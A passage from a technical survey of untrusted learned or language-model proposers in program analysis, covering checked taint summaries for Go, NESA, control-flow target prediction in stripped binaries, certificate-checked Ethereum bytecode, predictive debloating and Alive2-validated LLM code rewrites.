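In the example, the solver gives `parseReq` its all-to-all summary, which leaves nothing to prove, so the checker never has to trace data through the complicated parser. This is safe because `ProcessReq` doesn't pass log to the parser, so the parser has no data from log to put into req. For `logReq`, the solver allows body → log, req → log and log → body, so the checker must rule out log → req, body → req and req → body.

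The checker then starts again on `logReq`. Go gives the method its own copy of the string `body`, so the type analysis removes the flow req → body. The immutability analysis removes the other two flows, because nothing in `logReq` writes to `req`. The immutability analysis had failed on `ProcessReq` as a whole only because of the parser. No flows remain, so the checker accepts the model's original guess.

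`logReq` starts a new thread, which makes an analysis that follows the order of statements unreliable. The pointer analysis used here ignores that order, so its result holds for every order in which the threads might run. An analyst computing a summary from scratch would have to know in advance that such a crude analysis was precise enough. Here the model has already guessed the summary, so the analysis only has to be precise enough to prove that guess.

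The solver is also partly an untrusted proposer. If it returned a solution with fewer flows than possible, the checker would only have more to rule out. But if it violated a hard constraint, the checker could accept an unsound summary, so the part of the solver that enforces those constraints must be in the trusted base.

The checker is incomplete, so it may reject a correct summary. This can happen because the pointer analysis is too imprecise, or because the solver finds several equally large solutions and the checker tries only one. In a recursive program, the checker gives up if it returns to a method whose deduced summary it still cannot prove. It also rejects summaries of methods that use global variables, because the format cannot describe flows through them. After a rejection, an analyser could use the all-to-all summary, which would be less precise, or analyse the method in the ordinary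 way, which would take longer.

### Results on six Go projects

An agent built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the summaries. It could read the source code, look up types and pointer information, and run the checker on its own guesses. It could also ignore the checker, so Kishor and colleagues ran the check again on every summary after the agent had finished.

The model guessed summaries for 97 methods that had slowed the ordinary taint analysis or made it unreliable. Some were interface methods, which can have hundreds of implementations in a Go program. A summary of an interface method must be sound for every implementation, so the 97 summaries covered 2,535 methods. The checker proved the summaries sound for 93% of these methods.

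| Project | Methods | Proved sound | Taint analysis without summaries | With summaries, including the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sample (encryption tool) | 551 | 99.9% | 26 seconds | 36 seconds |
| amazon-ssm-agent (server management) | 1,952 | 91% | Over 30 minutes | 174 seconds |
| badger (database) | 11 | 36% | 47 seconds | 42 seconds |
| govatar (avatar images) | 6 | 100% | 57 seconds | 56 seconds |
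| ofxgo (financial data) | 3 | 33% | Over 30 minutes | 17 seconds |
| prometheus (monitoring) | 12 | 100% | Over 30 minutes | 211 seconds |

The 93% is a poor measure of how well the model guesses. Two projects supply 2,503 of the 2,535 methods, and for more than 2,000 methods the model gave the all-to-all summary, which passes without proof. The checker rejected the summaries of 118 methods, all in amazon-ssm-agent. Kishor and colleagues trace these rejections to an interface method with many implementations, whose summary the agent gave up on making sound. Because each guess is counted once per implementation, a few guesses account for most of the total. In the four smaller projects, the checker proved 23 of 32 methods sound and rejected none. The other nine received an intermediate verdict, "soundy", explained below.

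The speed results are more impressive. Without summaries, the taint analysis timed out on three of the six projects. With them, it finished on all six and settled nine properties that had previously timed out. Kishor and colleagues call these properties proved, but each of the three projects contains at least one real flow from a source to a sink, so for some of the nine the analysis must have correctly reported a flow rather than proved that none exists.

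The times in the table exclude the agent's work, which took four to twelve minutes per project. That makes the first run on a small project much slower than ordinary analysis. But the agent writes its summaries once, while the checker must rerun after every change to the program, and checking took at most 141 seconds. Taint analysis, the obvious alternative for computing the summaries, timed out on two projects. It finished quickly on the other four but gave sound summaries for less than 10% of the methods.

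A sound summary can still be useless if it has too many flows, and the checker doesn't prevent that. Kishor and colleagues tested for this problem separately, using 16 properties such as "user input never reaches a log". They kept only cases where the analysis gave no false alarms without the model's summaries. For the projects that timed out, they checked this with careful hand-written summaries. The model's summaries added no false alarms in any of these cases. All-to-all summaries were evidently precise enough for most of the methods, as one was for the parser in the example. Other properties could need more detail, and then the model would have to leave out more flows and the checker would have to prove more.

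### What the proof takes for granted

The trusted base is much larger than that of a register-allocation validator. It includes the pointer analysis and the taint analysis within each method, both from Argot, a set of analysis tools for Go. The implementation also assumes several facts without checking them.

One assumption is that the program has no data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one writes to it. A race could let a method read or change data that does not appear among its inputs and outputs. Unsafe pointer arithmetic, which adds an arbitrary offset to an address, has the same effect and can reach almost any object in the program. In either case, even the all-to-all summary may be unsound and therefore not a correct fallback.

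Soundness also depends on a complete call graph, the map of which methods can call which. If the graph omits a method, the checker misses that method's flows. Call graphs recovered from machine code are especially prone to such gaps.

The experiments also used Argot's predefined summaries for Go's standard library, because the library's code contains features that the checker cannot handle. Kishor and colleagues assumed that these summaries were sound. A missing flow in one of them could hide a leak in any program that uses the library, even if the checker verified all of the model's guesses.

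The proofs hold only for the version of the application that was checked. Suppose the checker has proved a summary for an interface method with 40 implementations, and a developer then adds a forty-first that writes its input to a log. The summary may now be unsound, even though nobody has changed it.

The checker follows only explicit flows, in which data itself moves from one place to another. In `ProcessReq`, a caller who receives an error learns that the body was empty, so the return value reveals something about the request. The checker reports no flow from `req` to `ret`, which is correct under its definition. An attacker who can observe many such outcomes may be able to piece together a secret that never flows explicitly.

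### Sound, unsound and "soundy"

Some language features are so hard to analyse that tools usually ignore them. One is reflection, which lets a program find methods or fields by name while it runs. If the checker rules out every forbidden flow but finds reflection or unsafe memory operations in the method or anything it calls, it labels the summary "soundy".

The word "soundy" comes from *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015), a manifesto by ten researchers in program analysis. They wrote that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of made deliberately unsound choices. An analysis is soundy if it accounts for every behaviour of most language features but deliberately ignores some behaviour of a few, and experts know which ones. For instance, JavaScript's `eval` runs text as code, and an analyser may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless the text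 is known in advance.

Like Heo and colleagues, they argue that full soundness often makes an analyser too imprecise and too slow. An analyser that assumed `eval` might do anything would have to store and process a huge number of impossible behaviours. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, add that designers also give up soundness to spare users from writing annotations. According to the manifesto, code editors, bug finders and many security tools can tolerate an analysis that misses some behaviours.

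The gaps can be large, though. An analyser that ignores reflection can miss most of a large Java program, and few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`. Livshits and colleagues objected to papers that mention such exceptions only in passing, because readers may conclude that the analysis is sound. They asked researchers to name each unsound choice and measure its effect on the programs they test, for example by comparing the analysis results with what the programs do when they run. Smaragdakis, one of the ten, notes in his lecture slides that published soundness proofs typically cover a limited language, while the problems come from dynamic features of the full language. Kishor and colleagues' proofs also cover a small language, with a few kinds of statement, and an informal argument extends them to Go, which has no formal semantics.

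A soundy label on an individual method is more useful than a general disclaimer, because the user can see which methods to check. About 2% of all methods received one, but in badger and ofxgo roughly two thirds did. Kishor and colleagues inspected the summaries in those two projects by hand and found them sound. Their taint analysis then used soundy summaries alongside proved ones. That is reasonable for finding leaks, but someone who needs a proof that no leak exists would have to inspect or replace every soundy summary.

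### A model that answers the questions itself

NESA, which first appeared under the name LLMSA, has a language model decide whether data flows from one expression to another, and uses the answer without proof. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *NESA*, divide an analysis into small questions connected by logical rules. One rule for finding a web vulnerability amounts to:

report (a, b) if a is a source, data flows from a to b, and b is a sink.

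NESA uses a conventional parser for facts about the program's form, such as which expressions are arguments of a call, and a model for questions about meaning, guided by a description and some examples. It calls the model only after the other parts of a rule have narrowed the candidates, so the model usually has to judge one specific pair of expressions instead of listing every flow in the program. On 100 test programs in which an attacker can choose the file that the program opens, NESA found 90% of the bugs, while a version in which the model had to list everything at once found none.

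Wang and colleagues also tested NESA on TaintBench, a collection of Android malware with known taint flows, using the 70 flows that stay within a single file. Precision here means the share of warnings that are real, as in machine learning, and recall means the share of real flows found. The number of false alarms can be calculated from the two percentages.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Real flows found | False alarms |
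|---|---|---|---|---|
| NESA with GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.27% | 78.57% | 55 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo alone | 40.00% | 22.86% | 16 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 70.59% | 68.57% | 48 | 20 |
| CodeFuseQuery (conventional) | 70.73% | 41.43% | 29 | 12 |

Splitting the problem into small questions gave an old, weak model higher recall than a much stronger one. Better models help further, and with GPT-4-Turbo, NESA made no errors on four of the six kinds of bug in a standard test suite. But we cannot tell from these past tests which flows NESA will miss in a new program.

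A wrong "yes" from the model can cause a false alarm, and a wrong "no" can hide a leak. NESA treats both answers alike, whereas Kishor and colleagues' checker requires proof of every "no". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can accumulate. If the model judges each step of a five-step flow correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole flow right only about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest discarding flows that contradict the order in which the program runs, but this partial check can only remove false alarms, not restore flows that the model missed.

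Wang and colleagues accept these errors for two practical reasons. The first is that most analysers work on the intermediate code that a compiler produces, so they cannot handle a program that is unfinished or won't build. C and C++ projects use more than 20 build systems and 36 compilers, and each combination can cause problems. Wang and colleagues could not compile the TaintBench applications. Kishor and colleagues' checker needs types, pointer information and a call graph for the whole application, so it could not have analysed them.

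The second reason is that developers often need an analysis that no existing tool offers. In a Microsoft survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 21% of developers had stopped using analysers because the tools did not meet their specific needs. For example, a taint analyser that tracks whether one value depends on another cannot determine whether a zero reaches a division unchanged. Adding that check usually takes expert knowledge of the analyser's internals. In NESA, a new analysis takes about 11 rules on average, plus prompt files of around 43 lines each.

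This trade-off can be worthwhile for finding bugs. NESA reported 18 memory leaks, places where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, in two open-source projects totaling 126,000 lines of code. Thirteen were real, and the developers fixed all 13. The analysis took less than an hour and cost $2.68.

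## Recovering control flow from machine code

NESA can analyse source code that nobody has managed to compile, but security analysts often have only the compiled program. Before they can analyse or change it, they need its control-flow graph, a map of which blocks of instructions can run after which others. BOLT, the layout tool described in the compiler section, needs this graph too.

Most of the map is easy to draw, because a direct jump or call contains its destination. An indirect one takes its destination from a register or from memory, so the destination may depend on the program's input. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries*, recorded such transfers in running programs and sorted the distinct pairs of source and target into four kinds:

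| Kind | What it does | Share of recorded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Goes back to wherever the current function was called from | 47.5% |
| Indirect call | Calls a function whose address the program looks up | 34.2% |
| Jump table | Picks one of several cases inside a function | 15.0% |
| Indirect tail call | Ends a function by jumping to another one | 3.3% |

No algorithm can find the exact targets of indirect jumps and calls in every program. Analysers of source code can use types to narrow the possibilities, but companies usually ship programs "stripped" of names, types and function boundaries. Even finding the instructions can be hard. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, so a tool that starts reading one byte too late may find a different but valid-looking sequence. Some compilers also place data among the instructions.

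### Five real targets

Suppose a program accepts five commands, numbered 0 to 4, and a compiler turns the choice between them into a jump table:

```
1  if cmd > 4: goto error      # cmd is never negative
2  t = table[cmd]
3  goto t                      # the indirect jump

   table:  addresses of open, read, write, close, reset
   limit:  4198400             # an ordinary number
```

Nothing in memory marks the end of the table. An analyser has to find the test on line 1 and work out that it limits the jump on line 3. If its limit is one too low, it may stop at `close` and return four targets. If its limit is one too high, it may read 4198400 as another entry. That number could happen to be the address of another piece of code, `log`, and the analyser would then return six targets.

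| Tool that uses the list | Four targets, `reset` missing | Six targets, `log` added |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser that deletes unreachable code | Deletes `reset`, so command 4 fails | Keeps code it could have deleted |
| Enforcement tool that blocks unlisted jumps | Blocks command 4 in a correct program | Lets an attacker divert the jump to `log` |
| Bug finder | Misses any bug in `reset` | May raise a false alarm about an impossible path |
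| Rewriter with a run-time fallback | Runs command 4 more slowly | Carries an unused case |

The list of six targets is an over-approximation, so most tools can use it safely. But an extra target can cause damage when a rewriter moves the program's code and updates every address in the table. If the rewriter treats `limit` as a sixth address, it will change an ordinary number, and the program will compute with the wrong value.

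*BinRec* (Altinay, Nash and colleagues) describes a real program that uses the image library libjpeg and has a loop limit whose value falls in the range of its code addresses. The rewriting tool McSema mistook the limit for an address and changed it, which altered what the program did.

We can now state when a wrong list makes a program less optimised but not incorrect. Let T be the set of targets that the jump can really reach and P the predicted list. Two conditions must hold:

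- The tool's changes are correct whether or not the extra addresses in P are real targets. The tool may keep code because of an extra address, but it must not alter data.
- Either P contains all of T, or the running program checks each destination and sends any unlisted one to code that behaves as the original did.

The guarded call in the compiler section meets the second condition with a run-time check. A bug finder that never runs the program has no such check, so it needs a complete list of destinations. An enforcement tool no longer blocks attacks if it sends every unlisted destination to working code.

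### Graph networks that predict targets

Learned predictors usually estimate, for each possible source and target, whether control can pass between them in that direction. *Resolving Indirect Calls in Binary Code via Cross-Reference Augmented Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuCall, a model for indirect calls. Earlier models treated machine code as text and replaced every address with the same placeholder. This hid useful evidence, such as when an instruction and a table of function addresses refer to the same place in memory. NeuCall represents the program as a graph, with nodes for code and data and edges for these references.

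Zhang and colleagues labeled their training data by compiling programs from source and using type information to work out which functions each call could reach. Their collection contained 2,680 stripped x86-64 programs. In tests, 97.1% of the targets NeuCall predicted were real (its precision), and it found 93.3% of the real targets (its recall). Nothing checks the predictions, so a tool that relied on them alone would miss the other 6.7%.

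Liu and colleagues, including several of NeuCall's developers, extended the approach to all four kinds of transfer in their model ICFlowNet. They wanted to use evidence far from the jump. In a graph network such as LOUPE's, each round of updates carries information across one link, so a network with four rounds cannot connect a call to a function address recorded five links away.

ICFlowNet adds two artificial nodes, called hubs, to the graph. One links to all the code that might be the source or target of an indirect transfer, and the other links to nearby data. The hubs also link to each other, so distant evidence can reach a call in a few steps. The model learns all four kinds of transfer together because they share patterns. For jump tables, however, the evidence is usually close to the jump, and hubs made the predictions slightly worse, so Liu and colleagues did not connect the jump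 tables' targets to the hubs.

The full collection contains 15,901 stripped programs built from Linux packages. Liu and colleagues also recorded real runs of 1,351 of them. They kept all programs from one package on the same side of the split between training and test data, and removed test functions that closely matched training functions. Such overlap had inflated earlier results. When they removed it from the data for Callee, an older model, the F1 score fell from the published 94.6% to 90.9%.

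| Kind of transfer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect call | 96.55% | 95.82% |
| Indirect tail call | 97.28% | 96.32% |
| Jump table | 98.95% | 98.01% |
| Return | 98.05% | 96.55% |

ICFlowNet had an F1 score of 95.5% on indirect calls whose target was more than four links away or not connected at all. NeuCall, listed in this comparison as CupidCall, scored 82.5%.

High recall for individual targets still leaves many incomplete target lists. If ICFlowNet finds each target of a five-target jump table with probability 0.98, and its misses are independent, it finds all five with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, so about one list in ten would be missing at least one target. Real misses probably cluster, so fewer lists would be incomplete, but those lists would be missing more targets on average.

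The precision figures for calls and returns are even less informative about complete lists, because of how Liu and colleagues chose the false pairs. For each real target seen in a run, they added one false target from outside the compiler's set of possible targets. In their example, a call has three observed targets and ten possible ones, in a program with 1,000 functions. The test uses the three observed targets and three of the 990 impossible ones. It leaves out the seven functions that are possible but never observed, because nobody knows whether they are real targets.

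With equal numbers of real and false pairs, the precision and recall for indirect calls imply that the model accepts about 3.4% of the false ones:

0.9582 × (1 − 0.9655) / 0.9655 ≈ 0.034.

If that rate held for all 990 impossible functions, the model would add about 34 false targets to a call with three observed targets. A stricter threshold for accepting a pair would remove some of the false targets, but would probably also lose more real ones.

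Conventional analysers miss targets too. SJA, a jump-table analyser that uses no learning, found 99.8% of the targets in its developers' dataset but only 94.3% of those in Liu and colleagues' programs. Liu and colleagues suggest that newer compilers merge and rearrange tables in ways that SJA's rules do not cover. ICFlowNet did better on those programs, but nothing checks its output either. Liu and colleagues advise against using it alone to enforce control flow, where even a few missed targets may be unacceptable, and suggest using it to rank candidates or to supplement a conservative analysis.

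### Better predictions, fewer real targets

A conventional analysis can also use a prediction at an earlier stage. *DISA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to help BPA, a pointer analysis, work out which functions an indirect call may reach. To save time, BPA divides memory into blocks and treats everything in a block alike. It also assumes a pointer into one block never moves into another.

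Suppose a program stores three function addresses in an array and steps through them in a loop. If the whole array is one block, BPA finds all three targets. If the block also includes a neighbouring variable, BPA may add false targets, which is safe for most tools. But if a boundary wrongly splits the array after the first entry, BPA may treat the other two entries as unreachable by the loop's pointer. The boundaries are therefore a soundness setting, in the terms of the analyser section, although they resemble a precision setting.

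BPA originally used hand-written rules to place the block boundaries. Disa first decodes an instruction at every possible position in the code, including many instructions that the program never runs. A neural network then predicts which instructions access the start of a block, and a conventional analysis works out the addresses they use. This analysis turns the predictions into boundaries but does not check whether the boundaries are right.

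Wang and colleagues trained this part of Disa on 2,664 programs and tested it on 36 others. It identified blocks more accurately than the rules did, and the average number of targets per call fell by 4.4%. A shorter list could mean fewer false targets or more missing ones, so they also ran the programs and checked whether BPA had listed the targets that the calls actually reached. On most of the programs it had listed them all. The largest program, the compiler gcc, gave a different result:

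| Optimisation level of gcc | Targets per call: rules | Targets per call: Disa | Recall: rules | Recall: Disa | Recall: true boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | 540.8 | 447.1 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| O1 | 496.9 | 338.1 | 99.5% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| O2 | 440.9 | 431.1 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| O3 | 526.7 | 454.1 | 99.6% | 96.2% | 97.8% |

The last column uses boundaries from the compiler's debugging information, which Wang and colleagues treat as correct. Recall also falls with these boundaries, so the model's mistakes cannot explain most of the loss. A likely explanation is that code compiled by gcc sometimes violates BPA's assumption about pointers, and the coarser blocks had hidden the problem by merging memory that the assumption would have kept separate. Better predictions can therefore make an analysis less complete if one of its other assumptions is false.

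### A checked reading of Ethereum bytecode

Checking the proposed control flow before using it can contain such errors. A checker for the jump table would confirm that the program cannot reach line 3 without passing the test on line 1, and that nothing changes the table. It would then look up the table's five entries and compare them with the proposed list. It would reject the list of four, which omits `reset`, and accept the list of six.

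*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) describes Blanc, which applies this approach to the bytecode of contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, the low-level code that Ethereum's virtual machine runs. A 2,836-line Python program proposes the control flow. Although this program is not a learned model, Blanc treats its output as no more trustworthy than a learned model's.

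An attack in July 2023 shows why it can be worth verifying bytecode instead of source code. Several cryptocurrency pools on the exchange Curve used a lock to stop an outsider from calling one function while another was still running. The source code specified one shared lock, but a faulty compiler gave each function its own. Attackers exploited this to take assets worth tens of millions of dollars. Someone verifying the source code, assuming a correct compiler, would have concluded that the lock worked.

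Ethereum's bytecode has no separate instructions for calling a function within a contract or returning from it. Compilers use the ordinary jump instruction for both, which takes its destination from the top of a stack of values:

```
10  push 20            # where to continue afterwards
12  push 60            # where the function starts
14  jump               # a call, to 60
    ...
20  landing point      # execution continues here
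    ...
60  landing point      # the function
    ...
75  jump               # a return, to 20
```

The instructions at 14 and 75 are identical, but one is a call and the other a return, and only the contents of the stack distinguish them. The Python program works out which is which and records the result in a certificate. Each entry in the certificate gives a position in the code and describes each value on the stack there as a known constant, the current function's return address, or unknown. It also contains a tree of the instructions that follow, with each jump labelled as a branch, call or return.

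A function called `Cert.check` then compares the certificate with the bytecode:

1. It confirms that each instruction in the tree is the one encoded at that position.
2. It works out how each instruction changes the stack. After position 12, for example, the stack has 60 on top and 20 below. Baek proved that the rules for these changes agree with a formal model of Ethereum's machine.
3. At each jump, it confirms that the stack holds the destination named in the certificate. If the certificate claimed that the call went to 64, the check would fail, because the stack holds 60.
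4. It matches calls with returns. The call at 14 must leave a constant return address, here 20, and the jump at 75 must use the return address that the function received.

A companion function checks that every destination is a valid jump target. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, evaluates both functions, so Blanc, unlike EquiVM, does not rely on Lean's compiler being correct.

Baek also proved that if a certificate passes, any successful run of the bytecode is also a run of the program the certificate describes, under the versions of Ethereum's rules that the proof covers. No real path can be missing, so a safety property proved for that program also holds for the deployed contract. A second theorem works in the opposite direction and lets Baek prove that certain transactions will succeed and exactly what their execution fees will be.

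If the check fails, Blanc has no certificate to base proofs on, but the deployed contract is unaffected. The check can also fail when the proposed reading is correct. One compiler passes function addresses through an extra masking operation, and Baek had to extend the checker to recognise the result as a constant. He proved this extension sound once, for all certificates. Our jump table would fail the check as described, because its destination depends on the command and so is not a constant.

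Baek applied Blanc to eight contracts, whose bytecode came from seven compiler versions and an assembler. The contracts' certificates have between 7 and 211 entries. For a later Curve pool built with a corrected compiler, a second untrusted program of 444 lines proposes whether the lock is open or closed at each point where paths meet. A second check confirms that the protected code runs only after the contract has found the lock open. A learned model could replace either untrusted program without weakening the theorems.

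The theorems still rely on the formal model of Ethereum's virtual machine being correct. The model passes all 34,205 relevant cases in an official test collection, but tests cannot prove that it matches Ethereum in every respect. Users must also trust that the bytes Baek analysed are those on the blockchain, and must establish each theorem's assumptions for the contract they care about.

### Handling a missed path while the program runs

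Blanc's check works because a compiler usually leaves jump destinations on the stack as constants. A tool that cannot prove its list of targets is complete can instead prepare to handle a missing target at run time. BinRec (Altinay et al., 2020) finds targets by running the program on sample inputs and recording where each jump goes. Its omissions cause the same problem as those of a learned predictor.

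BinRec translates the recorded instructions into the intermediate code that LLVM uses, so that LLVM can optimise them or add security checks. It then produces a new program. If the sample inputs included commands 0 to 3 but never command 4, the new program's jump has only four cases. When a user enters command 4, the outcome depends on which handler the developer chose:

| Handler | What happens at command 4 |
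|---|---|
| Log | The program records the missing address and stops |
| Fallback | The program continues in the original code |
| Incremental lifting | BinRec translates the missing path and adds it to a new version; until then, the program stops or falls back |
| None | The program has no protection, because the developer assumed this could not happen |

Only the fallback lets the current version carry out the command correctly. The new program contains a copy of the original code and keeps its own record of what the original's registers and stack would hold. The handler copies this record into the real registers and jumps to the original address of `reset`. But the original code lacks any security checks that LLVM added to the translation, so it needs some other protection. The fallback also works only if the new program runs on the same type of processor.

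Testing every command would not remove the need for a handler. Altinay and colleagues found that the control flow of the Perl interpreter depended on where the operating system placed the program's arguments in memory. The same command can therefore take a new path on another machine, or even in another run.

*LeanBin* (Wodiany, Pop and Luján, 2024) combines recorded runs with a limited analysis of the code. When a recorded run took one side of an ordinary branch, the tool can follow the other side too, because the instruction contains that destination. For indirect jumps, it uses only the destinations seen in the recorded runs. The developer chooses between two ways of handling paths that are still missing. One adds a guard that stops the program if it reaches such a path. The other removes the missing branch, which can make the program smaller and faster, but Wodiany and colleagues warn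 that the program may then give a wrong result, hang or crash.

Neither approach makes rewritten programs much slower in ordinary use. On a standard set of benchmarks, BinRec's versions of optimised programs took 1.29 times as long to run as the originals on average, although one took 3.09 times as long. LeanBin's average was 1.21 times, on a different type of processor. Producing the new program can take far longer than running it. Wodiany and colleagues cite an average of 50 hours per benchmark for BinRec, whereas LeanBin's process took 1.78 times as long as a normal run.

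### Predicting which code to switch on

An attacker who finds a memory error often reuses code already in the program, chaining short sequences of instructions, called gadgets, to do something the developers never intended. Debloating makes this harder by removing or disabling code the program does not need. A learned model can predict which code is unneeded, but if it is wrong, the program may try to run code that is no longer available.

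*Combined Static Analysis and Machine Learning Prediction for Application Debloating* (Porter, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier systems that treat this problem differently. Chisel, the optimiser that deletes `reset`, uses a model to decide which code to cut before the program runs, and cannot restore it. BlankIt predicts which library functions a program is about to need, and switches on others if the program calls them. After a wrong prediction, it repeats the call under a slow memory checker to look for signs of an attack. Porter and colleagues judged this too slow for a whole application, which calls its own functions far more often than it calls libraries.

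Their own system, PDSG, works on programs with source code, so it can compute which functions each loop might call. Most of those functions do not run on any one occasion. Their example is a loop that handles requests:

```
service:
    while there are requests:
        e = do_work()            # calls aux1, then aux2
        if e: handle_err()       # calls rare_function
```

Before the loop starts, a decision tree predicts which functions will run, based on the arguments of the function containing the loop. PDSG then makes only the memory holding those functions executable. Here it would probably enable `do_work`, `aux1` and `aux2`, but not `handle_err` or `rare_function`. On average, the loops that Porter and colleagues studied could reach about 35 functions, and the model predicted that about six would run.

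Suppose a real error occurs and the program has to call `handle_err`, which is switched off. The decision tree can return only sets of functions that were known when PDSG built the program, so PDSG could identify every call that might lead out of a predicted set and place a correction point there. When the program reaches the correction point for `handle_err`, PDSG switches on the remaining functions that the loop might need, and the program continues. The program would still work even if every prediction were wrong. A prediction that includes too many functions doesn't harm the program either, but it leaves more code for an attacker to use.

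An attack can look like a wrong prediction, because in both cases the program reaches code that is switched off. PDSG distinguishes them by checking recent calls against a list of every pair of calls that can legally occur consecutively. A call to `handle_err` may follow `aux2`, because `aux2` is the last function to run before the test, but it may not follow `aux1`. If an attacker diverts the program from `aux1` to `handle_err`, the check fails and PDSG can stop the program. A direct jump to `rare_function` also fails while that function is switched off, because no correction point leads straight to it.

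| System | What it protects | Reduction in gadgets | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decker (static analysis only) | Application | 73.2% | 5.2% |
| PDSG | Application | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| BlankIt | Libraries | 97.8%, counting one type of gadget | 18% |

PDSG corrected an average of 3.8% of its predictions per program across 16 benchmark programs. This average gives every program equal weight, including one for which PDSG made only four predictions and got one wrong. Across all programs combined, PDSG corrected 67 of 11,250 predictions, or 0.6%. Most of the slowdown comes from switching code on and off. Prediction and correction together add about 1%, recording calls adds 0.5%, and checking them adds about 2%.

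The list of legal pairs can be slow to compute. For gcc it took nearly eight hours and produced more than 11 million pairs, although PDSG needs to do this only once per program version. The check is also weaker than the guarantee that the program keeps working. An attacker who diverts the program to `handle_err` immediately after `aux2` produces a legal pair of calls, so PDSG treats the attack as a wrong prediction and switches on the code.

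## Rewritten and decompiled code checked against the original

PDSG's model predicts which parts of a program to switch on, without changing what those parts do. A language model can also rewrite code, to make a program faster or to turn machine code into readable code. A mistake in the new code could change the program's results, so a safe design compares each rewrite with the original, as translation validation does for compilers.

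### What a rewrite may change

Requiring both versions to behave identically would rule out many ordinary optimisations. C and similar languages leave some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and compilers use that freedom to simplify code. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr therefore check for refinement instead of equivalence, meaning that the new program does only what the old one allowed.

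LLVM has two kinds of undefined behaviour. Immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, permits the program to do anything at all. An overflow in an addition that the compiler has marked as never overflowing instead produces poison, a marker that spreads through later calculations. Poison permits arbitrary behaviour only if the program uses it where it needs a definite value, for instance to choose a branch. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by what the original function does on each input:

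| Original function | What the replacement may do |
|---|---|
| Triggers immediate undefined behaviour | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return poison or any value, without triggering immediate undefined behaviour |
| Returns an ordinary value | Return the same value, without triggering immediate undefined behaviour |

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is the standard tool for checking this in LLVM. It translates the original function and its replacement from LLVM's intermediate code into logical formulas. An SMT solver then searches for an input on which the replacement breaks the rules in the table. If no such input exists, the replacement refines the original. Otherwise, the solver returns the input as a counterexample.

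Suppose x is a signed 8-bit number, so it lies between −128 and 127, and a model proposes replacing `x + 1 > x` with `true`. Neither version can trigger immediate undefined behaviour. Write p(x) for "the original returns poison" and v(x) for the original's value, with p′ and v′ for the replacement. The solver looks for an x such that

p(x) is false, and either p′(x) is true or v′(x) ≠ v(x).

| Meaning of 127 + 1 | Original at x = 127 | Original at every other x | Verdict on `true` |
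|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined | Poison | True | Valid, because poison permits any value |
| Wraps round to −128 | False, because −128 is not greater than 127 | True | Wrong, with x = 127 as the counterexample |

The solver can turn the addition and the comparison into a circuit of single bits and determine whether any setting of the input bits breaks the rules, without having to try all 256 inputs.

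Refinement works in only one direction. If overflow is undefined, a compiler may replace the comparison with `true` but not `true` with the comparison, because the second replacement would turn an ordinary value into poison at x = 127.

If Alive2 finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the compiler can keep the original code. Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-VeriOpt* that this fallback is always available when a model's output is LLVM code, so nobody has to trust the model.

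### Short rewrites

The example above is a peephole optimisation, which replaces a short sequence of instructions with a better one. LLVM contains more than 25,000 lines of C++ for such rules, and its developers keep finding cases that the rules miss. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LPO*, use a language model to look for more of them:

1. LPO extracts short instruction sequences from programs that LLVM has already optimised.
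2. The model proposes a better version of each sequence.
3. LLVM's own optimiser checks the syntax and tidies the proposal. LPO drops the sequence if the result is no improvement.
4. Alive2 checks that the proposal refines the original.
5. If there is a syntax error or a counterexample, LPO sends it back to the model, which gets two attempts in all.

In one case, a program limits a number x to the range 0 to 255. LLVM's code took the smaller of x and 255, then separately tested whether x was negative and, if so, used 0 instead. The better version takes the larger of x and 0, then the smaller of that and 255, which saves an instruction.

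LPO found up to 22 of 25 missed optimisations recently reported to LLVM. Souper and Minotaur, two conventional tools that search for better instruction sequences, found 15 and 3 of them. Over eleven months of intermittent testing, LPO also found 62 new ones. LLVM's developers have confirmed 28 of these and had already fixed another 13.

A rewrite of one sequence is of limited use until someone generalises it. For example, a compiler can replace x × 8 with a shift of x by three bits. The general rule replaces x × C with a shift by k bits, provided that C = 2^k. A model that omitted this condition would produce a wrong rule. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) describes a system in which models generalise rewrites and Alive2 checks the results. A correct rule can still make code slower, because refinement does not cover speed.

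### Loops that handle eight items at once

Many processors can apply one instruction to eight integers at a time. Compilers try to convert ordinary loops to this form, which is called vectorisation, but they give up if one pass of the loop might depend on another. Take this loop:

```
for i = 0 to n-2:
    a[i] = a[i] * c[i]
    b[i] = b[i] + a[i+1] * d[i]
```

Each pass reads a[i+1], which the next pass changes. Three leading compilers left the loop unchanged for this reason. GPT-4 wrote a version that loads the eight old values of a[i+1] before it stores any new ones. That version ran about twice as fast as the code from Intel's compiler and about eight times as fast as GCC's.

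In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 vectorise 149 such loops, with up to 100 attempts at each. They first ran the original and the new version on random data and compared the outputs, then used Alive2 to check the versions that passed.

| Result | Loops |
|---|---|
| Every attempt failed the tests | 24 |
| Passed the tests, and Alive2 proved it correct within bounds | 57 |
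| Passed the tests, but Alive2 found a counterexample | 37 |
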